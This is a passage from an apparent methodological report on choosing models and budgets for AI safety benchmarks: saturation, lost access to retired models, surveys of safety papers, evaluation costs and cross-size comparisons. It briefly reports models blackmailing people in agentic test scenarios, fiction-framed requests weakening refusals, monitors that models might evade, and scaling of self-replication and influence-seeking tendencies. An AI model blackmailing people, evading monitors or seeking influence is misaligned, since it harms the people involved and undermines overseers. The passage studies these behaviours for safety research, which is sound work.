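| Behaviour of a deployed system, including refusals | Fast, when the product or its policies change | The assistant refuses 80% of the prompts |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Varies, and a pattern may outlast the score | Requests framed as fiction succeed more often than plain ones |
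| Effects on people and institutions | Often more slowly | Bank staff check emails less carefully once they have an assistant |

Nobody has yet tested whether claims go out of date in this order, but it is plausible, and it fits Reiter's view that shared failures are more interesting than rankings. Most headline numbers from safety benchmarks are refusal rates, attack success rates or rankings, which go out of date quickly for both frontier and small models. A study of why fictional framing works is more likely to last, and for such a study, being able to inspect the model may matter more than an extra year of capability.

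Some test programmes rerun everything on each new release. For teams that cannot do this, Iacono suggests choosing a small set of difficult and borderline cases in advance and running only those on the successor. Three of the 40 studies clearly reran at least some of their tests on a newer model. A small rerun can only detect large changes. If the fraud team reran 40 of its 200 prompts and measured an attack success rate of 15%, the 95% margin would be about 11 percentage points either way. The team would notice if half the attacks succeeded on the new model, but it could easily miss a rise from 15% to 20%.

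### When the benchmark itself goes out of date

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest level that seems achievable on that benchmark. If the top models' scores are that close but could still rise a lot, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

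To measure saturation, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of 0.7 or above as high.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of test items, *n*, where the usual formula uses *n* itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model refuses 98% of the fraud team's 200 prompts and the fifth best refuses 95%. The index is then 0.83, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.07, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own data, the ranking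 of benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category.

They applied the index to 60 benchmarks and found high saturation in 29. Given how much the categories depend on the formula, "nearly half" is a rough figure. The comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more informative, though several are weaker than they look:

- **Age.** Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a joint analysis.
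- **Number of test items.** This was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the index in the fraud example would fall from 0.83 to 0.55 without any change in the models' scores.
- **Secret test questions.** These made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.
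- **Open-ended answers.** Benchmarks with free-form answers saturated about as much as those with multiple choice.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also younger, which explains most of the difference.
- **Expert authorship.** Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The most practical lesson for the fraud team is to write more prompts and have people who know about fraud write them. Keeping the prompts secret may still be worthwhile because developers would find it harder to train on them, but four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy helps.

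It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety, because only one of the 60 benchmarks is dedicated to it. That benchmark, AIR-Bench, tests whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies forbid. Saturation can also mean something different for safety than for other skills. If every leading model solves a set of school mathematics problems, the models have probably learned school mathematics. But leading models may all refuse the same 200 fraud prompts either because they have become safer or because their developers trained them on those prompts or similar ones. Fraudsters can disguise their requests in new ways, so a perfect score on old prompts is weak evidence of robustness.

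Saturation also depends on which models a team tests, because the definition covers only the top models. If all the frontier models refuse 97% to 99% of the prompts while small models refuse 60% to 90%, the benchmark can no longer rank frontier models but still works well for comparing defences on small ones. Harder prompts would make it useful for frontier models again, but all the small models might fail them, and the team would then need a separate set of prompts for each group.

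### Rerunning a test when the model has gone

Developers replace small open-weight models as quickly as large closed ones. Google has followed Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. But anyone who saved the weights of Gemma 2 can still run it, while users lose access to a closed model when its developer stops running it.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002 is an early example of a company restricting access to a model used in research. Many researchers used it to study how models write code, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would switch the model off three days later. It then kept access open for a time to researchers who applied, so they needed the company's permission to repeat earlier experiments.

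Access can also disappear for reasons outside a developer's control. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier. According to Iacono, access returned on 1 July. A team halfway through a benchmark run would have lost almost three weeks without knowing whether it could finish.

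Even while a closed model is available, testers may not know exactly which model is answering. Iacono notes Anthropic's report that requests to Fable 5 could go to another model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered Fable 5's safeguards. This matters more for safety benchmarks than for most others, because their prompts are the most likely to trigger safeguards. A reported refusal rate for Fable 5 might include refusals by Opus 4.8. This may be acceptable to a bank choosing a product, since its customers would get the same treatment, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to understand one model.

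Reporting the exact model version helps, but many researchers leave it out. Only 7 of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit gave a dated version or something equally precise. In the medical survey by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify the version. They point out that nobody can repeat a trial of a closed system if the trial reports neither the version nor the date of access. Even a precise version number is little help in rerunning a study once the developer has switched that version off.

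With saved weights, a team can also run new tests on old models. Suppose the fraud team writes 200 new prompts in 2027 and measures an attack success rate of 10% on the latest models, down from 15% in 2026. The models may have improved, or the new prompts may be easier to refuse. If the team still has the weights of a 2026 model, it can run the new prompts on that model too. A success rate close to that model's 2026 rate would suggest that the two sets are about equally hard for it, and that the newer models are safer. The team cannot make this check if it tested only closed models in 2026 and their developers have since retired them. Including at least one open-weight model in every round would avoid this problem, even if the team is mainly interested in frontier models.

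## Surveys of which models safety research has needed

Anthropic and OpenAI both claimed in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models. In 2026 an analyst reviewed 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 to see which of them could have used a weaker model. Only 13 of the 477 that received a score seemed to need a frontier model for their main result. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the companies' claim, but it is less informative for benchmark developers than it seems.

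### The four-step scale

The analyst took the contributions from three annual lists of technical safety work and asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score each one from 1 to 4. For each contribution, it received the paper's text and date, the models used in the paper, and information about the most capable model of the time. It found too little evidence to score 44 of the contributions.

| Score | Meaning | Example | Contributions |
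| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The main result needs no AI model | *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) | 59 (12.4%) |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) | 248 (52.0%) |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) | 157 (32.9%) |
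| 4 | The main result needs a frontier model | *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) | 13 (2.7%) |

The reward hacking paper consists mainly of definitions and proofs about AI systems that score well on a flawed measure of success. The latent adversarial training paper presents a way to make models more robust and demonstrates it on an image classifier, a text classifier and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. All three models were well below the frontier in 2024.

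*Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models acting as agents in a fictional company would turn to harmful acts such as blackmail. It included leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, but DeepSeek-R1, which was no longer at the frontier, also blackmailed someone in 79% of trials of the main scenario. *Deliberative Alignment* describes how OpenAI trained o1, which was then about as capable as any model available, to reason about a written safety policy before answering.

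In the first two rows combined, 64.4% of contributions reached their main result with no model or with models below the frontier. This is the figure that most favours small models.

### What "needed" means here

A score of 4 is supposed to mean that nobody could have established the result without a frontier model, but papers rarely contain evidence about that. *Deliberative Alignment* scored 4 partly because OpenAI did not show a weaker model doing the same thing. If it had, the paper would probably have scored 3.

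The low scores have a similar problem. Researchers who can't get access to frontier models choose questions they can answer without them, so work that needs such access is less likely to exist. Interpretability is the clearest case. Of its 104 papers, 86.5% scored 1 or 2, but most interpretability research requires weights, and developers haven't released the weights of most frontier models. The papers show that researchers could do publishable work on weaker models, but not how much more those researchers would have learned from the weights of a frontier model.

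Models below the frontier are also not necessarily small or open. The weaker models in *Agentic Misalignment* included GPT-4o, which is closed, and DeepSeek-R1, which is open but has 671 billion parameters. The 64.4% is therefore not an estimate of how much safety research a team could do on one graphics card.

The survey also does not show that safety research can do without progress in AI, because its scale compares each paper with the best model of its time, and that standard rises every year. DeepSeek-R1 counted as a weaker model in mid-2025 but would have been at the frontier in 2023. The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, when capable chat models became widely available, and stayed between 61.3% and 64.8% through 2025. The analyst takes this stability as a sign that the minimum capability needed for safety research has not changed, but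 the share would also stay flat if researchers needed better models every year and always used year-old ones.

### Benchmarks depend more on strong models than other safety work does

Evaluations and benchmarks was the only subfield with a median score of 3, and 62.5% of its contributions scored 3. All 43 papers on theory and the foundations of agency scored 1 or 2. Control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. This subfield studies how to supervise a model that may be working against its developer, and a model too weak to get around a monitor is a poor test of that monitor.

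Highly cited papers also depended more on strong models. The analyst counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top quarter by citations per year, which meant at least 45.8. Of the 96 scored papers in this group, 44.8% scored 1 or 2 and 47.9% scored 3. Only seven (7.3%) scored 4, but they make up more than half of the 13 papers that scored 4 in the whole dataset.

Citations are a weak measure of importance, though. Papers with at least one author from a frontier laboratory made up 36.3% of those with a known affiliation but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. Access to better models may have made these papers more valuable, or readers may pay more attention to anything OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. Citation databases also tend to miss reports and blog posts.

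The figures on access are more useful to someone choosing models for a benchmark:

| Models used | All eligible papers (330) | Highly cited papers (93) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and closed | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Open only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed only, through an API | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Closed only, internal to a laboratory | 1.8% | about 3% |

The analyst concludes that influential papers stand out for the breadth of their access, since the share of work on open models alone halves among them while the share on closed models alone hardly changes. This slightly understates the change in closed-only work. The two closed-only rows together rise from 10.0% to about 15%, although with 93 papers this could be chance. The "open and closed" row may also include papers that never compared the two kinds of model, such as one that tested only Llama and used GPT-4 as its automated judge. Still, few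 influential papers relied on open models alone, so a benchmark developer who wants other researchers to use the results has some reason to include both.

### How far to trust the labels

The analyst checked ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by hand and agreed with five. All five disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the higher score in four of them. It tended to give a 3 whenever a larger model did measurably better, while the analyst gave a 2 if a weaker model had already established the main claim. The 32.9% at score 3 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

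This check barely tests the 2.7% figure, because ten random contributions would usually include none that scored 4. In a more helpful test, the analyst had GPT-5.6 Sol score the same 100 papers under three sets of instructions, one written to favour high scores and another to favour low ones. It gave five 4s under the instructions favouring high scores and none under the other two. The number of 3s ranged from 30 to 40. Even if one in twenty of the remaining papers were frontier-dependent and GPT-5.6 Sol had overlooked them, the total would rise only from 13 to about 36 of 477. Frontier-dependent papers therefore seem to be rare, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

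The dataset's omissions are harder to correct for. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the most recent of the three source lists, reports that its compilers were not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They did search widely, going through a year of alignment preprints and forum posts. But no public list includes the unpublished work inside frontier laboratories, where research that needs a frontier model is most likely to happen.

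### Establishing a result and measuring a current risk

The scale records whether a weaker model could establish a paper's main result. Many people who run safety benchmarks want to know something else.

Suppose the fraud team finds that Gemma 4 12B helps with 5% of plainly worded requests and 15% of requests disguised as fiction. This shows that fictional framing can weaken a model's refusals, and the work would score 2 on the four-step scale. A bank about to give its customers an assistant based on Claude Opus 5.5 needs to know whether that assistant has the same weakness and how often it fails, which the team can find out only by testing the assistant.

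The same is true of *Agentic Misalignment*. The 79% blackmail rate for DeepSeek-R1 was enough to show that a language model could resort to blackmail in such a scenario, so the paper scored 3. That figure did not indicate the rate for Claude Opus 4, which people were using at the time. One model is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible, but a claim about how often a particular product misbehaves requires testing that product. The finding that only 2.7% of contributions needed a frontier model therefore supports using weaker models to discover and explain failures, but not to estimate the present danger from frontier systems.

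Testing the right model can still be difficult. Because o3 misunderstood the original setup, the researchers had to adapt the blackmail scenarios for it, which makes its results harder to compare with those of the other models.

### What researchers do with open weights

The other main argument for open-weight models is that testers can look inside them. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined how often researchers do this or anything else that requires a model's weights. It reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, such as Llama 2 or Mistral. Researchers did so in 258 of them. For comparison, the study also included 137 papers that used closed models.

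They sorted what researchers did with the models into eight uses:

| Use | Requires weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on new examples | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Other modifications, such as editing single layers | Yes | 16% |
| Continuing the original training on large datasets | Yes | 8% |
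| Combining models or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
| Measuring performance on different hardware | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | No | Left out |

The shares total more than 100% because many papers involved several uses. The qualifier "mostly" applies because some companies offer a limited version through an API. For example, researchers using OpenAI's fine-tuning service could upload a 512-megabyte file and adjust a few settings, but could not see what changed inside the model.

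Researchers did little with closed models except prompt them. All 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned a closed model, always through OpenAI.

These figures show what weights make possible, but not how often researchers who choose an open model need its weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted the model. A researcher who downloaded Llama 2, sent it 500 questions and counted the refusals would not appear in the 258.

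That omission matters because most safety benchmarks, including the fraud team's, work this way and never need the weights. Miller and colleagues therefore classify benchmark evaluation as prompting, and one of their examples is a coding benchmark that compared 26 open and closed models through prompting alone. So the argument that testers need to look inside a model may be strong for interpretability, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary refusal test.

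It does apply to tests of altered copies and of defences that involve training, and to studies of which internal processes led to a harmful answer. It also applies to attacks that use a model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect its output.

A team that plans none of these has other reasons to want an open-weight model, such as being able to rerun the test years later. Even for plain prompting, the kind of access can matter. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who tested the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's website because GPT-4 had no API at the time. The researchers could not tell exactly which version they were testing or control how random its answers were.

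### The sizes researchers choose

Researchers who need weights seem to prefer models far smaller than the largest available. In an online discussion about releasing weights, one commenter wrote that safety researchers had "barely used" the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and had instead worked with an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 or with Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. The commenter had looked for counterexamples twice but gave no count. Someone replied that people did use the 70-billion-parameter Llama and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models over time.

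The likely reason is hardware. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes and would need 28 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, while the distilled version fits on one.

Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues covered had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is consistent with both comments. But they chose the eight model families in advance, partly by number of downloads, and did not include DeepSeek's, so their sample could not have shown whether researchers adopted R1.

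Neither survey of papers covers 2026, so the evidence for that year is indirect. *SSP-Bench*, published that year, included Gemma 3 models of one to 27 billion parameters, but a single benchmark proves little. Changes in the models are more informative. The largest open-weight models have become harder to run, with Kimi K3 more than four times the size of R1. Small ones have improved enough for Qwen 3.5 Flash to score slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both changes give researchers more reason to work on the weights of a small model, so the preference for small models has probably lasted.

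Hardware is much less of an obstacle to prompting, because companies host the large open-weight models and charge by the token. *Agentic Misalignment* included R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, another very large open-weight model.

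## Records of what evaluations cost

A frontier model can cost 200 times as much per token as a small one. Even so, running a simple refusal test on a frontier model often costs less than a researcher's weekly pay. Price matters much more when the model works as an agent or when the tester is looking for rare failures.

### The price of a simple benchmark

The number of tokens a model writes in a test is the number of prompts times the number of repeats times the length of each answer. For a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, run five times with answers of 512 tokens:

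5,694 × 5 × 512 ≈ 14.6 million output tokens

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models, put the price of GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. *TraceBench* (2026) lists the large open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 at $1.20. Anand, in *the falling cost of intelligence*, mentions a hosted price of 5 cents per million tokens for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small open-weight model. That seems to be the input price, and output often costs four or five times as much, so the table assumes 25 cents. The table also includes Claude Haiku 5.5 at 50 cents.

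| Model | 512 tokens per answer | 5,120 tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.7 Flash (small, open) | $4 | $36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small, closed) | $7 | $73 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (large, open) | $17 | $175 |
| GPT-6 Astra (frontier, closed) | $729 | $7,288 |

The last column allows for reasoning tokens, which providers charge for as output even if the tester never sees them. At 100 tokens each, the prompts would add only $28 to the bill for GPT-6 Astra.

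The judge can cost more than the model under test. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, used the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 to check answers, at a cost of less than $50 for over 10,000 queries. At half a cent each, judging all 28,470 answers in the example would cost about $142, many times the cost of generating them with the small models.

A team that runs a small model locally pays for hardware instead of tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, assumes $1.50 an hour for an A10, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. If the card produced 1,000 tokens a second by answering many prompts at once, it would finish the short answers in about four hours, for $6. But a team that rented it for a week and left it idle after that would pay $252. Local hardware is economical only if the team keeps it busy or needs the weights anyway.

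Staff time is harder to price. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, to measure one model on its software tasks. This should take a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and several people review suspicious runs. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one week of work comes to $4,000, more than five times the $729 for GPT-6 Astra's short answers. A team with a finished refusal benchmark therefore has little financial reason to leave out frontier models, unless it plans to run the test many times.

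### Why agents cost more

An agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. At each step, the software usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step task requires the model to read:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1.275 million tokens

That would cost $12.75 at GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens. But providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. With the 90% discount that Artificial Analysis reports and a 25% surcharge for storing new text, the cost falls to about $1.85.

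Estimates that ignore these discounts can be far too high. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley discusses a widely quoted figure of $12,500 for one 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That figure applies the output rate, which was five times the input rate, to every token. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) analysed 58,197 records of agents at work and found that inconsistent cost accounting can distort comparisons between agents.

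The cost records come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents under standard conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. Costs vary widely around that average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found costs from 8 cents per task with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

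More recent records allow comparisons on the same tasks. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction finance, and *Frontier3DBench* (2026) tests them on building 3D objects and scenes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the cost of simulated attacks on a computer network.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
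| --- | --- | --- |
| CFAgentBench: 40 tasks, five runs each | $0.78–$2.98 | $12 (Claude Haiku 4.5), $57 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Frontier3DBench: 145 tasks | at least $65 (DeepSeek), $223 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | $146 (OpenAI's Sol), $809 (OpenAI's Astra), $3,070 (Anthropic's Opus) |
| AISI network attack: ten runs of 100 million tokens | $12 (DeepSeek V4-Pro), $460 (GLM-5.2) | $850 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The figures for *Frontier3DBench* and AISI are published averages multiplied by the number of tasks or runs. *CFAgentBench* calculated its Claude costs from the number of tokens another model used, so real Claude runs could cost more or less.

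Open weights don't guarantee a low price. GLM-5.2 cost more than half as much as Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3.1 Pro cost more than Sol and scored ten points lower. Costs also differ widely among frontier models. Sol scored highest of all the models and cost about a twentieth as much as Opus. A team that can afford only one frontier model might therefore start with a cheap one, unless it wants to draw conclusions about a particular product.

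Tokens can also be a minor part of the cost. In a security review of its own computing environment, AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens but needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important findings from the rest.

### Repeated attempts and rare failures

A robustness test needs many answers per request because an attacker can reword a request and try again, while a test of plainly worded requests needs only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At that rate, if the fraud team sent each of its 50 requests only once, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. Making 100 attempts per request would take 5,000 answers, and if another model wrote the attacks, the team would have to pay for that model's tokens too.

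Measuring how consistently an agent behaves also adds to the cost, because it requires repeated runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running every HAL test eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, ran each model once, and suggests that the original OSWorld also used single runs partly because each could cost thousands of dollars.

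Some failures are so rare that even one per request would be unusual. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who does 10,000 runs has only a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs on average. A 95% chance takes 29,956 runs. To estimate the failure rate with a 95% margin of about 20% of the rate itself, the tester needs around 96 failures, which takes about 960,000 runs.

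| Goal | Runs | GLM 4.7 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Agent at HAL's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of seeing the failure | 6,900 | $1 | $177 | $13,000 |
| 95% chance | 30,000 | $4 | $767 | $55,000 |
| 99% chance | 46,000 | $6 | $1,179 | $85,000 |
| Estimate of the rate to within 20% | 960,000 | $123 | $24,600 | $1.8 million |

The two model columns are based on 512-token answers and exclude prompts and judging. The 28,470 answers in the earlier example come close to the 95% row, but they provide less information than 28,470 independent runs would. A model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again, so new prompts are usually more informative than repeats.

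Comparing two defences is also expensive. A researcher needs about 470,000 runs per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other, once in 20,000 runs rather than once in 10,000. That would cost about $60 per defence on GLM 4.7 Flash and $12,000 on GPT-6 Astra. Small models have their clearest cost advantage in such comparisons, provided the defences work the same way on small and frontier models.

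The judge's mistakes become a serious problem at these rates. In 30,000 runs, the tester can expect three real failures. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would add 30 false alarms, and someone would have to read all 33 answers to find the real failures.

### Falling prices, and who benefits from them

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold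 a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

At the average rate of decline, a test that costs $729 on GPT-6 Astra would cost $56 next year and about $4 the year after on another equally capable model. This is a large saving for a researcher who can use any model of that ability, for example one that can criticise its own answers or carry out a long deception. But the other model's refusal rate could be quite different from GPT-6 Astra's.

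Testing GPT-6 Astra itself means paying that model's price, and the prices of individual models fall slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a given model falls by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. For models of equal quality, it found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which is only about twofold. This estimate may differ from Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu measured prices across the market. A 13-fold fall is too optimistic for budgeting around a named product.

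Running frontier models does not get cheaper at the same rate, because each release changes which models count as the frontier. METR (2026) distinguishes the cost of reaching a fixed score from the score a model reaches at a fixed cost. The first measure is defined only for models that can reach the score, so a fall in it is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year while the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. Zhu likewise found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

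Better agents also need longer tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million. A tester who kept last year's token limit to save money could therefore greatly underestimate what a new model can do.

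Individual runs are still affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive when many tasks are each run several times. At that average, 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost $3,500. Costs grow much less for an ordinary refusal test because its answers are short.

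### Cheaper test designs

A large benchmark can be shortened because many of its items provide almost the same information. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking. The tinyBenchmarks project reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. An error of that size is acceptable for an exam score of 80% but too large for measuring a failure rate of 2%.

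Savings on agent tests are smaller. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable when the software around the model changed. This design could help a bank decide which assistants to examine more closely, but it could not help the bank estimate how often the assistant it chooses will fail. It would also discard the tasks on which almost every model behaves safely, where rare dangerous failures are most likely to appear.

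An adaptive test chooses each item based on the tested model's earlier answers. In the statistical model that Ndzomga uses, an item's information about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. An item with even odds provides about 13 times as much information as one that the tested model fails 2% of the time. This advantage is theoretical rather than measured, and it depends on knowing each item's difficulty in advance. Difficulties estimated on last year's models may be wrong for new ones, especially if developers have since trained against the same attacks.

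*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed, so that the tester can stop the run. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while preserving the rankings. Stopping early is riskier in safety tests, since an agent may behave well for 40 steps before doing something harmful.

**Screening on small models.** A team can run every prompt on a small model and send only the most promising ones to a frontier model. Flash-HELM similarly gives every model a cheap test and the leading models a thorough one. In the example of 5,694 prompts, screening on GLM 4.7 Flash would cost $4. Taking the 500 prompts that caused the most failures in that screening and running each five times on GPT-6 Astra would cost $64. The total of $68 is 91% less than the cost of the full run.

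The saving is worthwhile only if the small model fails on many of the same prompts as the frontier model. The team can check this by running 500 randomly chosen prompts from the rejected 5,194 on GPT-6 Astra, for another $64. If none caused a failure, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the rejected prompts, or roughly 31, would do so in a similar test. If several did, the team would know that the screening was missing failures, and would still have spent less than a fifth of the cost of the full run.

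## Experiments that compare models of different sizes

A small model can stand in for a larger one only if the gap between them is predictable. Researchers check this by giving the same test to models of several sizes. They have found some clear trends, but who trained a model, and how, often matters more than its size.

### Models from one family

The cleanest comparison uses models from a single family, because they have the same developer and usually have similar architectures and training data. The fraud team could run its 200 prompts on every Gemma 4 model, plot the attack success rate against size, and fit a line to estimate the rate for a larger model.

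Comparing models of different sizes does not control for safety training. A developer may give its small models fewer safety examples than its large ones, or train them to imitate a larger model. If Gemma 4 12B then refused less often than a smaller Gemma, researchers could not tell whether size or training caused the difference. They can remove this doubt by training every model themselves, but few can afford to do that with large models.

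Extrapolating the trend to other model sizes adds more uncertainty. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports how often harmful requests succeeded when testers used a jailbreak. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In Meta's Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion.

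Suppose a tester had only the two smaller models in each family and extended a line through their rates to predict the rate for the largest. Such a line is usually fitted to the log-odds of each rate *p*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a line in plain percentages would eventually fall below zero. The line gives the right direction in both families. It predicts 22% for the largest Llama model, which is fairly close, but 33% for the largest Qwen2.5 model, more than two and a half times the measured rate.

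### Risky tendencies before safety training

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of uneven safety training by training 255 models of their own with no safety training. They trained 85 models on each of three datasets, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. For each amount of computation, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text.

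They wanted to know whether the gap between two tests grows or shrinks as models improve. Researchers often describe a model's error *E* as a power of the computing power *F* used in training:

*E*(*F*) = *α* × *F*^(−*β*)

Here *α* sets the initial error and *β* the speed of improvement. Dividing the error on one test by the error on a baseline test gives another power law:

*G*(*F*) = *γ* × *F*^(Δ*β*)

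In this formula, *γ* is the initial ratio of the two errors and Δ*β* is the baseline's *β* minus the other test's *β*. The gap shrinks if Δ*β* is negative, because the other test improves faster, and widens if Δ*β* is positive.

In one example, a hundredfold increase in computing power reduced the error on science questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the error on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities error to science error fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δ*β* of about −0.05. A tester with only the smallest model would have reported a weakness in the humanities that had almost disappeared in the largest. But extrapolating the same trend over another hundredfold increase gives a ratio of 0.83, which would put the models well ahead in the humanities. The gap is more likely to level off near zero, and Held and colleagues treat these formulas as descriptions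 of data, not fundamental laws.

The method was applied to 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour, which Anthropic had generated with a language model, to measure the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer. Answers in favour of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely as computing power increased, but answers that suggested scheming or resistance to correction did not. For scheming and resistance to correction, the largest change was a fall of 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which amounts to less than one point over the whole range.

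The study is weak evidence about frontier models. Its models answered questionnaires and took no actions, and later safety training could change their answers completely. The models were also tiny. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, modest by current standards, used more than 200 times as much compute as the largest models in the study.

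### Attacks, defences and computing power

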